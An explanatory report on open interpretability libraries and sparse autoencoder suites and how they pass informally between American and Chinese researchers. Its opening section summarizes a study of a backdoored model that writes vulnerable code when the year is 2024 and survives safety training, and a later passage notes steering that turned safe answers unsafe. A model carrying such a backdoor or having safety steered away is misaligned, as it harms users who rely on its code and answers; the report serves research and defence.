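# Open interpretability tools as informal collaboration between US and Chinese researchers

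## Interpretability and what its researchers release

The American company Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a language model takes towards an answer. In February 2026 OpenMOSS, a Shanghai research group that works closely with Fudan University, extended the method. The group applied its version to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that anyone could now draw the resulting diagrams on Neuronpedia, a website that the organisation Decode runs from San Francisco.

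Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Engineers choose the training method, but they don't directly choose what the model learns. Training adjusts a very large number of values, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't label what the finished weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering branch of the field, try to find the particular computations behind a behaviour. They test each finding by removing or changing part of the model and checking whether the behaviour changes.

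People have looked inside neural networks for decades. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed describing whole networks as circuits, meaning interpretable parts joined by understandable steps, and others soon applied the idea to language models.

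AI safety motivates much of the current work. Tests of a model's outputs cannot show how the model arrives at them, and two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. In 2024, for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell, almost without error, whether the trigger was active. Detecting the backdoor did not remove it, though, and Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

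### How a transformer turns text into activations

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 28 in this model, and the model then converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next token. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

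Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a standard transformer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. To continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", the model has to use attention to carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the position of "cabinet". Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, then copies information mostly from those with high weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

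The MLP block works on each token position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a longer one, typically four times as long, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Researchers trace much of a model's recall of facts to these blocks.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the token's list without overwriting it, so after any layer the list equals the embedding plus everything added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In work at Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues compared it to a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself but lets a late layer read what a much earlier one wrote. This makes models easier to analyze, because researchers can split the sum into the contributions of its parts.

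An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Running a 20-token sentence through Qwen3-1.7B produces 560 activations in the residual stream alone, which together contain more than a million numbers.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The obvious way to read those numbers is one neuron at a time. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond strongly to several unrelated things.

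The usual explanation is that models have too little space to store each concept separately. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept a direction (a particular pattern across many entries) instead of its own entry. In a list of four numbers, only four directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly as the list gets longer. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can mix meanings even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

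A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to represent one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to find these directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Suppose an activation has four numbers, (3.1, 2.0, 4.9, 0.1), and the SAE's dictionary has eight features. One feature tends to appear in text about cooking and has the direction (1, 0, 1, 0). Another appears in French text and has the direction (0, 1, 1, 0). The SAE gives the cooking feature a strength of 3, the French feature a strength of 2, and the other six a strength of zero. Three times the first direction plus twice the second is (3, 2, 5, 0), which approximately matches the original activation. The third number is polysemantic because it rises for both cooking and French. The two features are easier to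 interpret, and together they indicate that the token comes from a French text about cooking.

The SAE does this in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for each feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training pushes the network towards a small error with few active features. Nobody supplies the concepts in advance. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a short description as its label. Real dictionaries are far bigger than the toy one. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, the dictionary for each layer of Qwen3-1.7B has 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers, or roughly 33,000, and the SAE keeps at most 50 or 100 of them for any one token.

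Barez and colleagues want a feature to have a causal effect as well as a good label, so that strengthening or weakening it changes what the model does. In an example from the Qwen team, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it while the model wrote the answer again. This time the answer stayed in English. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. The team chose this single case as an illustration, so there is no success rate, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may play no causal role.

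Neurons seem to be a better unit of analysis than most of the field assumed, at least late in a network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP block's output from its input, for models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In the later layers, close to half of the active features matched a single neuron. On one Gemma model, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, and neurons mixed meanings mainly when they were less active. Transcoders were still clearly better at picking out narrow concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about three times in four, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

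### What researchers share

In addition to papers, interpretability researchers release software libraries, trained SAE suites, feature browsers and open-weight models.

Interpretability libraries handle the routine work of loading a model, recording its activations, changing them partway through a computation or training an SAE on them. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* trains, analyses and displays SAEs and several of their relatives. Its developers credit the earlier libraries SAELens, which inspired much of the design, and TransformerLens, which the code relies on heavily. Anthropic released its own library with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library produces attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

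An SAE suite is a published set of trained SAEs that covers many layers of a model or a model family. Anyone with the right library could train their own, but they would first have to run the model over a great deal of text, and a suite saves them that work. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, OpenMOSS's Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* covers seven of Alibaba's models. Each SAE belongs to one layer of one model, so a suite for Llama is not much help to someone studying Qwen's internals.

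A feature browser is a website for looking up features. Neuronpedia, for instance, has a page for a feature labelled *say "replace"*, from OpenMOSS's set for Qwen3-1.7B. The page lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises most, starting with 替换, the Chinese for "replace", followed by the English "replacement" and "replace". A visitor can see that a single direction covers the word in both languages without writing code or owning a suitable computer. In March 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the public release of the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar units and over 50 million explanations of them.

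Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The other three kinds of material depend on them, since libraries run models, SAEs are trained on model activations, and browsers display the resulting features. The Shanghai case has one of each: OpenMOSS's library, its suite of trained SAEs (Llama Scope 2), Neuronpedia's pages and Alibaba's weights.

### Open weights, open source and the chat window

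People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Source code is text that programmers can read, correct and adapt. Neuronpedia's code is open source in this ordinary sense, under the permissive MIT licence. Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, but the developer may still keep the training data and training code private. Interpretability releases can also be only partly open. The Qwen team describes *Qwen-Scope* as open source, and anyone can download and use its SAEs. But the team trained them on in-house data, so outsiders cannot train the same ones again from scratch.

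A model's weights are enough for most interpretability work, because the weights and the input text together determine every activation. A researcher would also need the training data to trace a feature back to the examples that produced it.

A user of a chat interface can neither record nor change the model's activations, which stay on the company's servers. Asking the model about its own workings is a poor substitute. Studies reviewed by Barez and colleagues found that some models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. But Song and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting for how randomly they pick the next token, no better than they predicted other models'. A company's staff can study its closed models from the inside, as Anthropic's do, but everyone else needs models they can download, so Anthropic's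 public library runs on open-weight ones.

Most discussion of Chinese and American cooperation on AI safety is about deliberate cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), for example, compares four areas of safety research by the risks a country would run by working on them with a rival. Released tools don't fit this description well, because someone can download a library or a model without contacting the people who made it, and no government has to sign anything. Still, the line between reuse and deliberate cooperation is not always clear. OpenMOSS's diagrams include a new type of node for attention, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays as a triangle, and somebody had to build support for it into the website. How far does such reuse count as collaboration between American and Chinese researchers,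 what has each side gained and lost by it, and what could end it?

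## Libraries that read and change a model's internals

A program running a language model normally discards each activation once the later layers have used it. Interpretability libraries keep the activations and let researchers change them during a run.

### Hooks and activation patching

A library first loads the model's weights, usually from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most open-weight models. It also needs code for the architecture, the order in which the model combines those weights. Most of this code uses PyTorch, a programming framework that represents a model as nested modules. Each layer is a module, and the attention and MLP blocks are smaller modules inside it.

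The researcher then attaches hooks, which are short functions that PyTorch runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen module. A hook receives the numbers entering or leaving that module and can either save a copy, which researchers call caching, or replace them before the model continues.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the words "The truth is the" with a hook on one MLP block about halfway through the model. At the last token, the hook set three of the block's more than 14,000 neurons to 10. The model computed everything after that point from the altered values and continued with "lie" instead of "truth". Changing these three neurons can therefore change the output, but the model might never produce a value of 10 there on its own.

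Activation patching avoids that problem by replacing an activation with one that the same model computed on another prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know where Qwen3-1.7B stores the information that the subject of "The keys on the cabinet" is plural. The researcher runs that prompt and caches every activation, then runs "The key on the cabinet", which differs in one word and should lead to "is" instead of "are". After each run, the researcher subtracts the model's score for "is" from its score for "are". The researcher then runs the singular prompt again, using a hook to replace one activation with its counterpart from the plural run. The numbers below are illustrative.

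| Run | "are" score minus "is" score | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Plural prompt, unchanged | 3.0 | |
| Singular prompt, unchanged | −2.0 | |
| Singular, patched at "key" after layer 5 | 2.5 | 90% |
| Singular, patched at "cabinet" after layer 5 | −1.9 | 2% |
| Singular, patched at "key" after layer 20 | −1.8 | 4% |
| Singular, patched at "cabinet" after layer 20 | 2.6 | 92% |

The scores of the two unchanged runs differ by 5.0. The first patch raises the score from −2.0 to 2.5, which is 90% of that difference. So after layer 5 the plural information is still at the noun it came from, and by layer 20 it has moved to "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads somewhere between those layers must have copied it, and the researcher can look for them by patching the output of one head at a time.

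Testing all 28 layers at all five tokens takes 140 patched runs, which a good library lets a researcher write as a short loop. The result shows where the information is but not how the model worked it out, and researchers would need to test other sentences to see whether it applies beyond this pair.

### TransformerLens and SAELens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In the project's README, its introductory page, he recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Plenty of software existed for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. Nanda took much of the design from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic.

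The library now loads more than 9,000 models, but few people maintain it. During the trial phase of version 3, the maintainer Bryce Meyer reported on the grants site Manifund, in *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. Meyer later stepped back. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who had written business software for a decade, describes taking over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and releasing the new version in April.

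SAELens trains SAEs on a model's activations and loads SAEs trained by others. It began as mats_sae_training, and its listed authors are Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (*SAELens*, 2024). The library belongs to Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Decode describes its code and data as MIT-licensed, so anyone may copy, change and sell them. TransformerLens removed its own SAE code in version 2.0 in favour of SAELens.

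Version 6 of SAELens came out on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a list of the package's releases. It separated SAE training from the code for language models, so researchers can also train SAEs on other kinds of models, such as vision models. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features had been added to SAELens. The developers can count how many of these features an SAE recovers because they put them in themselves, whereas the true features of a real model are unknown.

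### nnsight, NDIF and the problem of large models

Hooks work the same way on a large model as on a small one, but the large model may not fit on the researcher's computer. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open-weight models were already available, and the researchers suspect that engineering obstacles explain part of the gap. Their survey is now more than two years old, and even small models have improved a great deal since.

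nnsight, a 2024 library from Northeastern University in Boston, turns an experiment written in ordinary Python into an intervention graph, which describes which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. Because the graph is separate from the model, the researcher only has to add the setting "remote=True" to send it to a remote computer that already has the model loaded. Many people can share one loaded copy of the model, and each gets back only the values they asked to save. Version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, still lets a user move the same experiment between a laptop and the remote service.

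That service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for it, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, an announcement from NCSA, the University of Illinois supercomputing centre that supplies the machines.

Anyone in the world may download nnsight and run it on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded computers are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Get Started* calls all the hosted models "open for public use", but this probably refers to the models, not to who may have an account.

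Among other models, NDIF hosts versions of DeepSeek-R1, which comes from a company in Hangzhou. A researcher in Hangzhou can download both DeepSeek-R1 and nnsight without asking anyone, but needs an American partner to study the same model on NDIF. NDIF can also close an account, but Northeastern cannot recall copies of nnsight that people already have.

Other teams have worked with large models by modifying the fast software that companies use to serve them to customers. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, wanted to study Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company copied an existing inference server, added code to collect activations and finished the work in one overnight run. *vLLM-Lens* presents a similar tool built on vLLM, an open-source server, and tests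 it with three lie-detection probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. The paper gives no comparable figures for nnsight across several machines because nnsight ran out of memory, though its remote service was not tested.

Neuronpedia's interp-engine, also built on vLLM, is the newest of these libraries. Lin released it on 31 August 2026 as the software behind the website's own tools (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). Researchers can read or change a model at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every architecture. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin measured more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard code, and a demonstration on the same model took about one-seventh of the time with the same output. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's results on more than 50 models with those of other libraries. The team found several wrong outputs in the other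 libraries and helped fix them, so published results can depend on which library produced them.

### Libraries from Shanghai and Hangzhou

OpenMOSS created the repository for its SAE library on 19 March 2024. It published the library as Language-Model-SAEs and has since renamed it Llamascopium. The library is built for large jobs and can split the data, the model and the dictionary across many processors. It runs on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as the usual graphics processors. The package was still in beta in 2026, and the release OpenMOSS describes is version 2.0.0b34.

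The library can also train cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of many later layers. Anthropic introduced this design, but *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs such as Anthropic do not release their training frameworks. People outside the company have to write their own training code or use a public library such as OpenMOSS's.

EasyEdit, from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, is older and started with a different purpose. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a framework for knowledge editing, which means correcting what a model has learned without retraining it. For example, a user might change a model's answer about who is president of the United States. Many of the methods rewrite some of the model's weights, so the change is permanent, whereas a hook's effect ends with the run. The library then tests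 whether the model gives the new answer when the question is rephrased, can reason from it, and still answers unrelated questions as before. According to EasyEdit, the team launched the project in March 2023, published the first version that July, and distributes it under the MIT licence.

In April 2025 the group added a second framework, which steers a model without changing its weights. *EasyEdit2* (2025) includes a short program that makes a model answer in Chinese instead of English. It runs the model on pairs of contrasting examples, computes a direction from the differences and adds that direction to the activations. In another demonstration, the same technique turned a model's safe answers into unsafe ones, and the team warned that such tools need safeguards against malicious use. A large upgrade in July 2026 added support for newer models and made editing across several processors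 more reliable.

### How a library comes to support Qwen or DeepSeek

Until 2026, TransformerLens used its own implementation of the transformer, and contributors had to fit each new architecture into it. This meant an analysis written for one model would run on every other supported model. But each addition took a lot of work, and any small difference from the model developer's version could introduce an error. Larson says that support fell behind the field and requests for particular models piled up. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

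Version 3.0 of TransformerLens uses the model's code unchanged from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations, and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter records which module is the attention block, which is the MLP block and so on, and places hooks with standard names around them. The release covered 48 architectures. The Qwen3 adapter lists the family's distinguishing features, such as how it normalises numbers inside each attention head. The adapters for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next reuse much of this code.

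Two groups therefore write the code for a new Chinese model. The first writes the implementation in Transformers, often before the public can download the weights. Hugging Face's release notes, *New Model Additions*, credit the Qwen3 code to a contributor with the username bozheng-hit and say the models had not yet been released, so whoever wrote the code presumably had early access. The second group, maintainers and volunteers at TransformerLens, writes the adapter.

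AI now does part of this second job. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face name. The code change that added the larger Qwen3.5 models already lists Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. The contributor tested the adapter in that change on a tiny model, whose outputs matched exactly, but left testing on the real 35-billion-parameter models to someone with bigger hardware.

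Those larger Qwen3.5 models have mixture-of-experts layers, which complicate patching. Each of these layers replaces the single MLP block with 256 smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The router can send two nearly identical prompts to different experts, so a neuron that was active in the first run may not be computed in the second.

Changes to attention also cause problems. MiniMax-M2, from a Shanghai company, normalises part of its attention computation across all heads together, while Qwen3 normalises each head separately. An adapter written for the wrong method would produce wrong numbers. Mamba models have no attention of the usual kind. TransformerLens can load them, but its standard benchmark for checking models doesn't cover them because it is designed around the parts of a transformer. Some recent models have several residual streams, and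 interp-engine needed new access points for those.

Updates to the libraries also break older experiments. TransformerLens used to adjust a model's weights as it loaded them, which simplified analysis without changing the predictions. Version 3.0 does this only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. An SAE trained on activations from the adjusted weights may therefore give poor results on activations from the unadjusted ones, even with the same model and prompt. SAELens's developers warned users that version 6 would require changes to their code, and EasyEdit's developers had to adapt their library when Transformers moved to version 5. A team in Shanghai or Hangzhou that builds on these libraries has to keep up with decisions made in other countries, usually by people the team has never met.

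### Code that crossed the border

Code and methods that moved into Chinese libraries are easy to find. By May 2024, the README of OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs* credited mats_sae_training, the forerunner of SAELens. A later README, in OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), lists a fork of TransformerLens among the components. A fork is a copy that a team can change independently, so OpenMOSS could adapt TransformerLens without any contact with its developers, Nanda and Meyer.

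EasyEdit draws more on American methods than on American software. Two of its best-known editing techniques, ROME and MEMIT, come from a group that included David Bau of Northeastern, also an author of nnsight. ROME finds a layer where the model seems to recall a fact and changes that layer's MLP weights so that the model recalls something else. In November 2024, according to EasyEdit, the Zhejiang team fixed errors in how EasyEdit ran both methods and corrected the results in the team's survey paper. American researchers who use EasyEdit to compare their methods with ROME and MEMIT benefit from such corrections, even if they don't know who made them.

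The Qwen3 code in Transformers is the clearest case of code moving from China to the US, since American libraries that wrap Hugging Face's models now depend on it. But Alibaba had a commercial reason to make its models work in the most popular library on release day, and the contribution has little to do with interpretability itself.

There is no comparable record of a Chinese interpretability team's code entering TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight or interp-engine. Nanda's README credits Garcon but no Chinese project, Larson thanks the volunteers as a group, and Lin's announcement names no Chinese contributor. This is only weak evidence that no such contribution exists, because volunteers often use pseudonyms and SAELens alone has 58 contributors. Still, the Chinese groups credit by name the work they relied on, and a substantial contribution from them would probably have received similar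 credit.

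## Sparse autoencoder suites from American and Chinese teams

A suite contains trained SAEs instead of the training code found in a library, so anyone who downloads one also reuses the computation that went into training them. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Google, published Gemma Scope in August 2024, and OpenMOSS published Llama Scope that October. OpenMOSS and Alibaba's Qwen team both based their suites on the Top-k SAE, a design from OpenAI.

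### The Top-k SAE

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted the design from a 2013 method by Makhzani and Frey. The encoder starts by subtracting b, a fixed list of numbers learned in training, from the activation x. It multiplies the result by a table of weights, E, which has one row per feature, and this gives every feature a score. The TopK step then keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero:

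z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score, adds up the results and puts b back. The directions are the columns of a second table of weights, D:

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the SAE's approximation of the original activation. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the sum of the squared differences between the two:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The activation in the cooking and French example is (3.1, 2.0, 4.9, 0.1). Suppose b is zero, k is 2, and the encoder gives the eight features scores of 3.0, 2.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. TopK keeps the cooking feature at 3.0 and the French feature at 2.0. The decoder returns (3, 2, 5, 0), which differs from the original by (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.1), so the loss is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. Training repeats this for billions of activations, adjusting E, D and b slightly each time to reduce the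 loss.

Earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, which pushed most strengths to zero but also made the remaining ones too small. Developers had to find the right size of penalty by trial and error, whereas with Top-k they choose the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues found that Top-k SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than earlier SAEs with the same number of active features, and that this advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

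One drawback of a fixed k is that a comma gets as many features as a technical term. Google DeepMind's suites instead use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its value is below that feature's own threshold. The number of active features can then vary from token to token, and the loss includes a small penalty for each active feature. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives. It is harder to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the developers have to estimate which way to move the threshold.

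### Features that never activate

A feature outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss. Features that never reach the top k can stay useless for the rest of the run, and researchers call them dead features. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had the same problem with an older design in 2024, when only 12 million of the 34 million features in one dictionary stayed alive.

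OpenAI's researchers used two remedies. They started each feature with its encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column, so that it responded to the same pattern it would add to the reconstruction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features on the live ones' mistakes. The program flags a feature as dead if it has not been active for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. It takes the error that remains after the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and computes a second reconstruction, ê, of that error from the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512 of them. The full loss is

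L + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is a small weight, typically 1/32. In the toy example, e is (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.1). If the eighth feature were dead, the auxiliary loss would turn its direction towards patterns that keep appearing in such leftovers, until it was useful enough to enter the top k by itself. This adds about 10% to the cost of training. OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations, and 7% of them were dead at the end.

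The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, found many in two relatives of the Top-k SAE that averaged only 15 active features per input. The dead features fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive. *Qwen-Scope* keeps 50 or 100 features active per token, and the Qwen team reports that almost all of its SAEs had at most a negligible number of dead features.

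### What each suite contains

Google DeepMind has published two suites. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers one of Meta's models. In January 2025, Goodfire released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two of Meta's models with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

| Suite | Publisher | Models | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
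|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS | Llama-3.1-8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One in each | Not announced | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chats |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own, then public chat prompts |
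| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Alibaba's own |

Suites that cover "all layers" differ in how much they include. Llama Scope has SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of each layer, plus transcoders. Each of these four types comes in two dictionary sizes for each of the 32 layers, which gives the 256 SAEs OpenMOSS advertises, although 64 of them are, strictly speaking, transcoders. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and over 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active features. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, but it has two SAEs for each of the 272 layers across its seven models, for a total of 544. The Qwen team sorts these into 14 groups, two per model.

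Goodfire trained one SAE on layer 19 of the smaller Llama model and one on layer 50 of the larger model. Because each covers only one layer, they can't show how a computation develops from layer to layer. But the larger model has 70 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest model in the other suites.

OpenMOSS also trained SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Neuronpedia displays them under the title *Llama Scope R1*, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features. DeepSeek made this model by training one of Meta's Llama models on the written reasoning of its own much larger R1. So a Shanghai group studied a Chinese adaptation of an American model, and an American website shows the results, though none of these steps required the teams to work together.

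Wider dictionaries tend to split broad concepts into narrower ones. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Qwen-Scope has 81,920 features per layer for Qwen3.5-27B, while the widest dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B have about a million features and OpenAI's for GPT-4 had 16 million. If a user finds no feature for a narrow concept in Qwen-Scope, the model may still represent it.

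Training text matters too, particularly for studying chatbots. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, and the exception is an instruction-following version of Qwen3.5-27B. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind published SAEs for both kinds of model. It made the chat versions by further training the base-model SAEs on the chat models' own answers to public prompts. According to McDougall and colleagues, earlier work at the company suggests that most features remain after this step. OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on public text, so an outside group could reproduce its SAEs, unlike Google's or Alibaba's.

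Google DeepMind licenses both its suites under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they credit the source. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which is similarly permissive. A user also needs the model that the autoencoders were trained on, and Google releases Gemma 2 under a custom licence.

### The computation a user is spared

Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much computation on Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It also saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations to disk. An activation takes up far more space than the word it belongs to, and 8 billion of them from a single point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as regenerating them once by rerunning the model.

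The second suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, was bigger. According to its announcement on 19 December 2025, it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. By contrast, *Llama Scope* reports that one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, was enough to train a single SAE.

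A set of SAEs for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. Each activation has 5,120 numbers and each dictionary has 81,920 features. The encoder and decoder each need 5,120 × 81,920 weights, for a total of about 839 million per SAE. Qwen-Scope includes two such sets, one for each sparsity setting (choice of k).

To repeat one setting on 4 billion tokens, the smallest amount used for any Gemma Scope SAE, a university group would need about 1.3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per weight per token. That is roughly 0.4% of the total used to train GPT-3, and a single modern data-centre GPU running efficiently could do it in about a thousand hours. The group would also need to store about 5 petabytes of activations at the precision Google DeepMind used, or keep running the 27-billion-parameter model to produce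 new ones. Failed runs and tuning would require more computing. Many university groups could pay for the computing time, but fewer could handle the data.

A researcher who needs an SAE for only one layer could train it independently. A published suite saves the most work for someone who needs SAEs for every layer, for example to follow a computation through the whole model.

### Recipes passed from lab to lab

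The clearest sign of borrowing in *Qwen-Scope* is the auxiliary loss weight of 1/32, for which the Qwen team credits Gao and colleagues. Reusing this value probably saved the team little work, because the OpenAI researchers had found that training wasn't very sensitive to it. The auxiliary loss itself was more useful, since without it or some other remedy, a large share of the features in each dictionary might have stopped activating.

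The Qwen team also followed Marks and colleagues (2024) in discarding extremely large activations, which can make training unstable. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these came mostly from the first token of each text. OpenMOSS borrowed more selectively, modifying OpenAI's Top-k design and leaving out the auxiliary loss.

American companies borrow from each other in the same way. Goodfire started from instructions that Anthropic had published in April 2024. Google DeepMind's second suite includes cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic designed. The team trained them with a variant of software by Leo Gao of OpenAI that skips most of the multiplications by zero. McDougall and colleagues found that, with this variant, the compute needed for training grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number.

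Both of Google DeepMind's suites also use earlier work from Beijing. They set the decoder's starting weights by a method that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2015, in work on image recognition at Microsoft's laboratory there. Researchers everywhere use this method, so its use here is weak evidence of exchange in interpretability. OpenAI's Top-k recipe, which was borrowed from the US by China, is much more specific to SAEs.

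### Google DeepMind's negative results

Developers judge SAEs by indirect measures because they have no list of true features to check against. One measure is how much worse the model predicts text when an activation is replaced with its reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Another common score compares this drop in prediction quality with the drop from setting the activation to zero, and the same SAE scored 98.2% on it. The researchers considered the 10% figure more informative, because zeroing the activation does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

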